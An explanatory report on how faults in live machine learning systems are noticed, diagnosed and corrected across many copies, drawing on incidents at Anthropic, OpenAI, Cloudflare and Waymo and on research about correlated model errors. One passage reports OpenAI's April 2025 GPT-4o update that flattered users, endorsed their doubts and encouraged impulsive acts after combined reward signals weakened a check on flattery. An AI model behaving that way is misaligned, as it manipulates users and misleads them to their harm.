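# Fast correction and redeployment of live machine learning systems at scale

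## What a live machine learning system is made of

A machine learning system is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, robotaxis, phone cameras and the filters that network companies use to tell human visitors from automated ones all work this way. A system is live once it serves real users or controls real machines, and it then usually runs as many copies. The copies have the same model, data and code, and therefore the same faults. To correct the system, its developer has to find the faulty part, change it, and get the change to every copy.

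### The path of one request

When someone asks a chatbot a question, the product around the model (the app or website) handles it first. The product attaches the earlier turns of the conversation and sets options, such as how much effort the model should spend. It also adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer that the user does not normally see. The model receives all of this as one long text. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services built on language models, treats the conversation history as the model's primary input. Two requests that arrive at once in the same session can silently delete a whole turn from the history, and the only symptom is a slightly less coherent answer.

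In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had three faults of this kind while the servers that run the Claude models worked normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists them. First, Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting. Second, a caching change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after an idle hour, but cleared it at every turn. Third, a line in the system prompt limited the text between steps to 25 words, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

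The text may also pass through a guard model, a separate, smaller classifier that screens requests or answers. Anthropic runs such classifiers on every request to its Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 models, and when one blocks a request, a less capable model usually answers instead. A guard model can block too much or too little. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked as a deliberate precaution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff later rewrote the classifier's rules, made new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this removed about 85% of the biology blocks.

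The next component is routing, which determines which model and which server handle each request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them according to the type and difficulty of the conversation. The router broke for part of a day during the launch, and GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to an OpenAI statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his weblog. In August 2025, a fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in load balancing. Follow-up questions tended to go back to the same wrong server, so some users got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

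A compiler translates the developer's code into instructions for a particular chip. On the server, a runtime then loads the model and does the arithmetic, producing the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Claude runs on three kinds of chip. On one of them, two calculations that should have agreed on the most probable next token ran at different numerical precision, so that token was sometimes excluded from the choice. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and the same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next.

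Similar effects occur in much simpler systems. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) measured them in text classifiers and found that padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, had the largest effect. Padding on the left shifts every real word to a new position, which for some classifiers amounts to a different input. Reduced precision and batch shape had smaller effects, mostly on cases already close to the decision boundary.

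Many models take in features, which are individual measurements computed from a request or from stored records. Cloudflare (2025), a company whose network carries traffic for other firms' websites, uses a model with about 60 features to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every five minutes, a database query rebuilds the file that lists these features, and the file then goes to every machine in the network. On 18 November 2025, a change in database permissions made the query return duplicate rows. The file grew past a limit of 200 features, and the software that routes customers' traffic crashed, even though nothing was wrong with the model.

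A live system also depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and on the collected data used for training. Data can go wrong in mundane ways, and *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, an early account from Google by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, gives the example of a feature that a system logged incorrectly for a few days. The paper also suggests that a mature system may be at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest moving data in and out.

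Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, sorted 156 serious incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025 by where they began. About 60% began in the inference engine (the runtime), 20% in infrastructure such as bad machines, 16% in model configuration and 4% in operations. Nearly three quarters showed up as a generic server error, so the count mostly covers requests that failed outright and is a poor guide to how often a system returns a wrong answer without an error.

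### Faults that no line of code contains

The prompt line, the effort setting, the database query and the routing rule were each written by someone, so an engineer who finds a mistake in one can fix it there. There is no such place to fix a behaviour that the model learned in training. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, as *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out, but those lines describe how the network learns, not how it recognises objects. Anyone with access can print every weight of the finished network and still be unable to explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

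For example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts, though nobody had programmed it to do so. In reinforcement learning, the last part of its training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together, these changes seem to have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI first altered the system prompt as a stopgap (a quick change that limits harm without removing the cause), then restored the previous model instead of repairing the faulty weights.

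Retraining is the usual way to remove a learned fault, but it has a drawback that Sculley and colleagues call "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model uses its inputs in combination, so changing one alters how it uses the others.

An engineer might try to correct a language model by editing its weights directly. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods for replacing a single fact in a language model. One of their examples changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models answered "English" as intended, but they also answered "English" when asked to complete a sentence saying what her mother language is *not*. All nine methods performed very poorly on such negations, which suggests that the edits had linked a name to a word without changing the fact itself.

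Weight-space programming is a newer and more promising approach, in which a general-purpose language model reads and rewrites another network's weights without any training run. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports the first results, including an increase from 7.9% to 48.1% on a mathematics test for the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B after changing 0.016% of its weights. It cautions that a search may have found such an edit without any understanding of the network.

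In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 138 damaged small networks to repair. Astra passed all 59 cases in which the weights alone determined the right answer. It passed 25 of the 79 cases in which the repaired network had to perform on real data that Astra had not received, the situation closest to a live system. The next version, Astra 6.2, passed 29 of 30 cases drawn from ten tasks on which Astra had done worst, only three of them repairs. Progress is fast, but these networks were small, and many of them classified photographs 64 pixels wide. *WeightBench* (2026), which includes models of up to 7 billion weights, adds that repairing one failure may not preserve a model's other abilities. A developer who edited the weights of a large live model would have to test the result as thoroughly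 as a retrained one.

### Four places where copies run

A developer has the most control over systems on its own servers. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users on 12 June 2026, after a US export-control order, and restored it on 1 July with a retrained guard model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Even on those servers, the copies are not all alike. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a product with fewer safeguards, so a fault in the weights would affect both products, while a fault in Fable's classifiers would affect only Fable. Claude also runs on partner companies' clouds, where fixes can arrive later. One name can cover several versions. ChatGPT received a new GPT-5.6 Sol in August, while the programming product Codex stayed on the July version (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026).

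A robotaxi company keeps its copies of the model in cars it owns, and it alone decides what they run. It can send them a new model over the network (an over-the-air update), call them in to a depot, or keep them off the road until a correction is ready. But it cannot swap the driving software of a car moving in traffic as it would restart a server.

The maker of a phone, home camera or private car prepares the update, but the customer owns the device. It has to be switched on and connected to receive the update, and often the owner has to agree. The correction must also fit on the device, and *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, notes that such devices work within strict limits on computing, memory and energy.

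The last part is the machines that run released weights, which anyone can download. Anyone with a copy can change it or leave it as it is. The developer can publish a better version but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

### Fault, incident, correction

Suppose a phone uses its camera to read road signs aloud. Its model learned from photographs of painted signs, and it reads a lit-up 30 on an electronic sign as 80. This is a *fault*, and every phone with this model has it, even those that are never pointed at an electronic sign. An *incident* is an event in which the fault causes harm, such as when a driver hears "80" and speeds through roadworks. A *correction* is a change that removes the fault. Here the maker would probably collect photographs of electronic signs and retrain the model.

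An *update* is any new version that goes out to the copies, whether or not it corrects something. If last month's version read electronic signs correctly, the maker can return to it, which is a *rollback*. A rollback doesn't help if every earlier version had the same fault. A retrained model that goes out this week, ahead of the regular autumn release, is a *hotfix*. If the new model reads electronic signs correctly but reads a painted 80 as 60, which the old one never did, the maker has caused a *regression*.

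An incident can end even though the fault that caused it remains. Ranganathan and colleagues found that engineers applied a "hotfix", meaning any manual change to code or configuration, in 28% of the incidents they studied. In 48%, engineers only monitored the problem because it was temporary or resolved itself.

### The stages of a correction

A correction goes through seven stages. People notice a fault, diagnose which part is causing it, and decide what to change. They then build the changed part, test it, spread it to the copies, and confirm that the fault has gone. The time to correction runs from the first occurrence of the fault until the last reachable copy is fixed. Published accounts contain enough dates to compare correction times roughly.

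| Part at fault | Company | What it changed | Time from introduction or first errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature file | Cloudflare | Restored an earlier file | 3 hours for most traffic, under 6 for all services |
| System prompt | Anthropic | Removed the line | 4 days |
| Weights of GPT-4o | OpenAI | Restored the earlier model | About 5 days |
| Caching code | Anthropic | Corrected the code | 15 days |
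| Server routing | Anthropic | Corrected the routing logic | 30 days to the first fix, over 42 to the last copy |
| Default effort | Anthropic | Restored the old setting | 34 days |

These are only a few cases, and the companies chose which to publish. The size of the change does not explain the differences in how long the fixes took, since Anthropic took 34 days to restore one setting and OpenAI took about five to put back a whole model. Much of the delay came before the fix itself. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints about Claude Code from the normal variation in user feedback, and with the effort setting it also had to be persuaded that its choice was a mistake.

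Cloudflare's timeline shows how long each stage of the correction took. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test caught them at 11:31. Diagnosis took much longer. The system kept recovering and failing again because only part of the database had the new permissions, so each run, every five minutes, could produce a good file or a bad one. Engineers suspected an attack. At 13:05 they applied a stopgap that routed two services around the failing software, and by 13:37 they were working on a return to an earlier feature file. They stopped producing new files and finished testing the old one at 14:24, and had it running worldwide by 14:30. Worldwide deployment therefore took six of the roughly 180 minutes since the first errors. Engineers had almost nothing to build because a good file already existed, whereas a learned fault with no sound earlier version would have required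 new data and a training run at that point. Confirmation took until 17:06, when the last of the affected services had restarted and error rates were back to normal.

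## One fault in every copy, and what delay costs

The phone that reads 30 on an electronic sign as 80 has a shared fault, meaning one that is present in every copy. Replacing the phone doesn't help, because the new one runs the same model. A cracked lens, by contrast, affects only one phone, so the owner can solve the problem by getting another.

Nuclear engineers have worked on shared faults since the 1970s, because two backup generators are little better than one if the same mistake disables both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the failure of several redundant components from a shared cause a common-cause failure. According to its guidance, finding that the remaining components still work does not reduce the potential for such a failure. Its database of these events also includes components that have not failed yet but have a deficiency that would make them fail when needed,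 and by that standard every phone with the faulty model counts as part of the event.

Two other kinds of failure can look like a shared fault from outside. In a cascading failure, one part fails and its load shifts to its neighbours, which then overload and fail, as sometimes happens in power grids. Disconnecting the machines from each other can stop a cascade, but it doesn't fix a shared fault, because each copy had the fault from the start. Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answer. In that case, no single file is at fault, and each company has to correct its own model.

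It is sometimes hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred Baidu robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Local police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*), which could mean a fault in every car's software or the loss of a central service that all the cars needed. Baidu would have to update every car in the first case and repair one service in the second.

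### The same average with a wider spread

Copying does not in itself raise the expected number of defects. If a unit has a certain defect with probability q, a maker of N units should expect Nq defective ones, whether it builds each separately or copies one design N times.

The number of defective units varies more around that average when the units are copies. If the units are independent, the standard deviation of that number is √(Nq(1−q)). If they are copies, either all N have the defect or none do, so the standard deviation is N√(q(1−q)). This is √N times as large as for independent units, or 1,000 times as large for a million units.

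If q is 1 in 1,000, a million independent units will have 1,000 defects on average, with a standard deviation of about 32, so the maker can plan for between 900 and 1,100 repairs. With a million identical copies, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that none are defective and a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them are. A repair shop with a steady flow of work suits the independent defects but is useless against a shared one. Fixing a shared defect requires a way to change a million units, even though the maker won't need it most of the time.

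Units do not have to be exact copies for this to matter. If every pair of units has correlation ρ, the standard deviation is √(1 + (N−1)ρ) times what it would be for independent units. For a million units, a correlation of only 0.01 makes it about 100 times as large.

### Counting the exposure

Exposure is the number of uses that meet the fault before its correction. As long as no copy has the fix, exposure grows steadily:

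exposure = copies × uses per copy per day × fault rate × days

The fault rate is the share of uses that meet the fault. Once the fix starts to spread, only the unfixed copies add to the total. The number of days then gives way to an integral over the share of copies that are still unfixed, s(t), which is 1 until the rollout begins:

exposure = copies × uses per copy per day × fault rate × ∫ s(t) dt

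If a million phones each read 20 signs a day and 1 reading in 100,000 triggers the fault, the phones make 200 wrong readings a day. If the fix starts to go out on day 10, they will have made 2,000 wrong readings by then. If the fix then spreads evenly over the next 10 days, half the phones are unfixed on average, which adds another 1,000 wrong readings, for a total of 3,000.

A day saved before the rollout starts prevents 200 wrong readings, while a day saved during the rollout prevents 100. The time to correction alone therefore doesn't measure the harm. If two fixes both finish on day 20, one that starts on day 10 allows 3,000 wrong readings, and one that starts on day 2 allows 2,200. Phones that never receive the fix can cause more wrong readings than either delay. If 5% of them stay unfixed, they add 10 wrong readings a day, or 3,650 in a year.

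The formula counts uses, not harm, and most wrong readings would probably be harmless because the driver can also see the sign. It also assumes a constant fault rate, but the conditions that cause faults come in clusters. A month of roadworks on a busy motorway could produce more wrong readings than the rest of the year.

### The argument for speed

All copies of a system share its faults, and a common condition can trigger a fault in many of them at once. Harm accrues until the developer corrects the fault, and the slowest stage of the correction limits how quickly that happens. A developer who starts building the means of correction only after a fault appears adds another slow stage. The means of correction must therefore exist before deployment.

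Copies of a system have the same faults, almost by definition, but they receive different inputs. In the example above, the owner of a single phone would encounter the fault about once in 14 years. Across the fleet it occurs 200 times a day, which harms more people but also gives the maker many more chances to notice it. The maker can then copy the fix to every unit that can receive it. When a human driver learns something from a near miss, nobody can copy the lesson to other drivers.

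A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows how one condition can affect many copies of a system at once. It put out traffic lights across the city, and Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 robotaxis blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Gioino. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. With so many signals dark, the requests formed a backlog and some cars had to wait for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, and they had worked in smaller outages.

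Even so, the cars all ran the same software and usually handled dark signals without trouble, crossing more than 7,000 successfully that day. Much of the trouble came from a shared queue that had not kept up with the size of the fleet. A developer could test every car thoroughly and still miss this kind of problem, because it appears only when many cars need help at once.

A company can sometimes limit the harm from a fault before correcting it. During the outage, Waymo paused its service and had its cars pull over and park, which limited the harm before any new software was ready. But a stopgap can also cause harm. Suppose a robotaxi fleet with a known fault injures 2 people per million miles and human drivers injure 5. If the company takes its cars off the road and the passengers travel with human drivers instead, more people will get hurt while the engineers work on the fix. Still, a copied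 system that is safer on average can do much more harm on a bad day than a million separate drivers would, because its copies can all fail at once.

The stages of a correction mostly happen one after another, so the longest stage accounts for most of the total time. If Cloudflare had sent out its old feature file twice as fast, it would have saved three minutes out of about 180. Sometimes better tools do not shorten the longest stage, such as persuading Anthropic that its effort setting was a mistake.

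These objections weaken the premises more than they weaken the conclusion that the capacity must exist before deployment. A saved earlier version, a way to pause the system and a tested route to every copy are hard to improvise during an incident. How much a developer should spend on them depends on the likely exposure and how much harm each event does. A developer with this capacity need not always use it at full speed, since an update is also copied to every unit and can introduce a new shared fault.

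### A fault that needs a rare condition

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi hit the pickup after wrongly predicting how it would move. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator, covers 444 vehicles and lists all of them as having the defect. It describes the chance of encountering a vehicle towed this way as exceptionally low.

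Every car had the fault, but almost none would ever meet the condition that triggered it. The two collisions still happened minutes apart, because the pickup was moving through an area where several Waymo cars were driving. Once one copy has failed, another copy nearby is much more likely to fail soon than the fleet's average rate suggests, so the argument for speed applies even when a fault is rarely triggered.

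Waymo began updating the cars on 20 December and finished on 12 January, 32 days after the first collision. If the update spread evenly, the fleet's exposure to the fault equalled nine days of the whole fleet running the old software before the rollout, and eleven and a half during it. The rollout therefore added more exposure than the stages before it, even though Waymo owned every car. That pace is easy to defend for a rare fault that had caused two low-speed collisions, but 32 days would have been far too long without a stopgap if the cars had been misjudging ordinary cyclists.

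### Different models that make the same mistakes

A company that worries about shared faults might keep a second supplier's model in reserve. This helps only if the two models fail on different inputs. The now substantial literature on whether they do began with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Earlier writers had compared this to a field with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. The paper showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

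In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on a list whose errors have already affected the first choice. A human evaluator would give it an independent ranking of the remaining candidates. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always a level of accuracy at which each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, although the two hires would be better in total if both firms used human evaluators. This happens because a firm that adopts the algorithm doesn't consider that choosing more accurately when it goes first leaves its rival with a weaker pool.

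That result depends on firms competing for the same candidates, so it has little bearing on phones or robotaxis, where one copy's choice does not usually take an option away from another. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) is more relevant to the question about a reserve model. It measures how often every system fails the same person, divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. If two systems each fail 10% of people, they should both fail 1% by chance. If they both fail 5%, the measure is 5.

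Bommasani and colleagues then trained groups of models either on the same examples or on separate examples from the same source. Sharing examples generally made the models fail the same people more often, but average error rates stayed nearly identical, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would not have seen the difference.

The results were mixed when the models shared a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. In the image tests, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than models built on a shared foundation, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. Among models built on a shared foundation, those that kept its weights fixed and added only a simple classifier had more failures in common than those that retrained all the weights. In the language tests, though, models adapted by a method that left 99.92% of the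 weights unchanged had about as many failures in common as fully retrained models.

Products from two vendors that build on the same base model may share many of its faults or relatively few. A customer can't tell which from the number of weights the products have in common, and has to test both on the same inputs. Even if the base model's developer corrects a fault, each vendor still has to rebuild and test its own version.

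*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on HuggingFace's leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. It also uses 20 models' ratings of 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. On HuggingFace, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guesses.

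When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or shared an architecture, but more accurate models also did this more often, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who had bought both models to guard against errors would have had almost no protection on these questions.

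There is some disagreement about what such figures mean. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two sets of multiple-choice answers, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But Jo and colleagues also found that this method can hide real similarity. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, because any question that all the models got wrong looked difficult. The correlation appeared after they added more varied models.

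This dispute matters less to someone choosing a reserve model than to the models' developers. If both models fail on a question, the reserve does not help, whether the models share a flaw or the question is hard. Developers may be able to correct a shared flaw in the training data, while a hard question may need a more capable model.

Most of the models that Kim and colleagues tested are now well behind the best current models, but newer evidence supports their findings. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language models trading in simulated markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from one company. It concludes that adding more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures. The simulation left out features of real markets that could make the effect larger or smaller.

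The main defence of monoculture is *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Critics fear that a shared hiring algorithm will shut some people out of every job, and a simulation by Kim and colleagues seemed to support them. In it, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Around 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

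These replies concern jobs, where one person's loss is another's gain. One person's wrong speed reading doesn't benefit anyone else, so the replies do not make shared faults in phones any less harmful. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome comes from one algorithm, because with many algorithms the result depends on how they interact. This applies to correction in general, because one developer with one model has only one thing to diagnose and fix.

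### A fleet on two versions

A developer can also create variety deliberately by running one version of the model on half the fleet and a different version on the other half. If each version has a given defect with probability 1 in 1,000, and the two are independent, the chance that the whole fleet has the defect falls to 1 in a million. The chance that exactly half the fleet has it is about 1 in 500. The expected number of defective copies does not change, and its standard deviation falls by only 29%, or by 13% if the defects have a correlation of 0.5.

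Independence is hard to achieve. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two failed together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

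Variety still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and more than two thirds of the groups never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs in a group, the figure was below 30%.

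Both studies tested programs that models had written, so they are only indirect evidence about the models themselves. Voting also requires several versions to process every input, so it can't protect a divided fleet, where each copy runs only one version. If a developer ran both versions on each device, a disagreement could at least make the device slow down or request help, but a vote between two versions couldn't settle it.

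A developer who wants two versions may not have to accept a less accurate one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. If only the first version is faulty, the developer can start switching to the second before anyone understands the fault. But the developer has to test and maintain two models, and correct any shared fault in both.

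## Noticing the fault

When a fault makes requests fail, the developer usually finds out within minutes, because servers count their errors and a monitoring program can raise an alarm as soon as the count passes a threshold. For example, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to return errors at 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026. Anthropic's public incident log, *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), shows that the company was investigating by 17:29 and that the errors were over by 19:20.

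A wrong answer is harder to notice than a server error because the server records it as a success. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% elsewhere. Monitors also had a higher false alarm rate for the generative AI services, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Some of this is probably because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. In the spring of 2025, monitors caught about 74% of the serious incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, but most of those incidents were server errors.

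### Why a fault looks like noise

A chatbot chooses each token partly at random, so even a faultless model can answer a question well once and badly the next time. Turning the randomness off does not quite solve this, because tiny rounding errors depend on the chip and on which other requests the server is handling. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran a small Llama model repeatedly on the same 25,282 test questions, changing either nothing or something that should make no difference, such as the type of chip. In each new run, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped from right to wrong or the reverse. The overall score moved by less than 0.2 percentage points because the flips nearly cancelled out.

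In the autumn of 2025, a growing number of people said publicly that OpenAI's Codex had become worse, although the company's usage and main product metrics showed no sign of it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a group of engineers investigated full-time for a week and found several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. More sessions had also grown so long that Codex had to replace the conversation with a summary, and its accuracy fell with each summary. Users had also connected more outside tools to Codex, although OpenAI's tests favoured simple set-ups. Some of the decline was therefore real, even though no recent change had caused it.

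The search also missed a fault that *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, a developer outside OpenAI, traces to a release on 1 October 2025. After that release, Codex removed certain settings before starting a user's programs. Programs use those settings to find their libraries, and without them some fell back on much slower methods and gave no error message. johnzfitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day, 100 days after the release. OpenAI's release notes confirm that the fault could make programs more than ten times slower. Only people with particular libraries had the problem, and their complaints that Codex felt slow looked the same as other users' complaints.

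A developer's tests can miss a fault because they differ from real use. Most test questions are short and start from an empty conversation, whereas people leave a session open over lunch, return to it and change their minds. Tests also usually run in a standard set-up, which may not include the server, setting or library that causes the fault. Two cases at Anthropic show how these problems combine.

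### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

On 5 August 2025, a routing fault began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer texts, and it continued at about that rate for more than three weeks. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. On 25 or 26 August (the company's account gives both dates), Anthropic also released new code for choosing tokens that left out the workaround from December 2024, which exposed the compiler bug.

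Then, on 29 August, a routine change in load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server during the incident.

Sonnet 4 may have had all three faults at once. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 produced corrupted output for three days, and the compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 and probably Opus 3. The corruption and the compiler bug did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, and very few of their requests went to the wrong servers. The complaints described different symptoms on different models, so the degradation looked random and inconsistent to Anthropic.

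The compiler bug was particularly hard to pin down. It was in the shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes. The error also changed depending on which calculation had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation that is slightly less efficient.

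Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then releases it to a canary, a small share of traffic that engineers watch for problems. The evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still be correct. A small canary is also a weak test for a rare fault. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, a canary of 10,000 requests contains only about 80 bad ones, mixed in with answers that users would have disliked anyway. A canary in early August also could not have shown the effect of the load balancing change on 29 August.

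Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users but kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to a load balancing change that seemed routine.

Anthropic reversed the misconfiguration on 2 September. On 4 September it withdrew the new token code from Haiku 3.5 and corrected the routing, though the routing fix did not reach all of its own platforms until 16 September. On 9 September Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found and resolved two issues. After more reports from users, it withdrew the same code from Opus 3 on 12 September.

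The company promised evaluations that could better tell working versions from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. It also promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

### Three product changes in spring 2026

Half a year later, Claude Code users complained again, and Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first. This time the faults were in the product around the model.

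On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. On 7 April, Anthropic restored the default to high.

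The caching fault began on 26 March and made Claude forgetful and repetitive in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It also made Claude Code reprocess the conversation more often, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits early. They reported the early limits as a separate problem.

The change had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the fault hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April. They later had two versions of Claude review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

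Anthropic added a line to the live system prompt on 16 April that limited text between steps to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the word limit on 20 April.

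| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Days | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server routing | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 (42 to all of Anthropic's own platforms) | Worse answers, often several in a row |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Foreign characters, syntax errors |
| Token choice | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9–10 and 17–18 | Answers that went wrong intermittently |
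| Default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Less intelligent answers |
| Caching | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| System prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Worse code |

These times include diagnosis and repair as well as noticing. The prompt line lasted only four days, but engineers were already looking for the cause of other complaints when it was added. The corrupted output was the next fastest to be corrected, and it had the most obvious symptoms, such as Thai text in the middle of an English answer. The two slowest corrections involved answers that were only worse than usual.

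Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version that customers receive. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will release any change that might make Claude less intelligent gradually, with a waiting period for problems to appear. Continuous evaluation of the servers, which Anthropic had promised in 2025, would not by itself have caught the caching fault, because the fault occurred only in Claude Code sessions that had been idle for an hour.

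### How many requests it takes

If a fault affects a share p of requests, the chance that at least one of n requests meets it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

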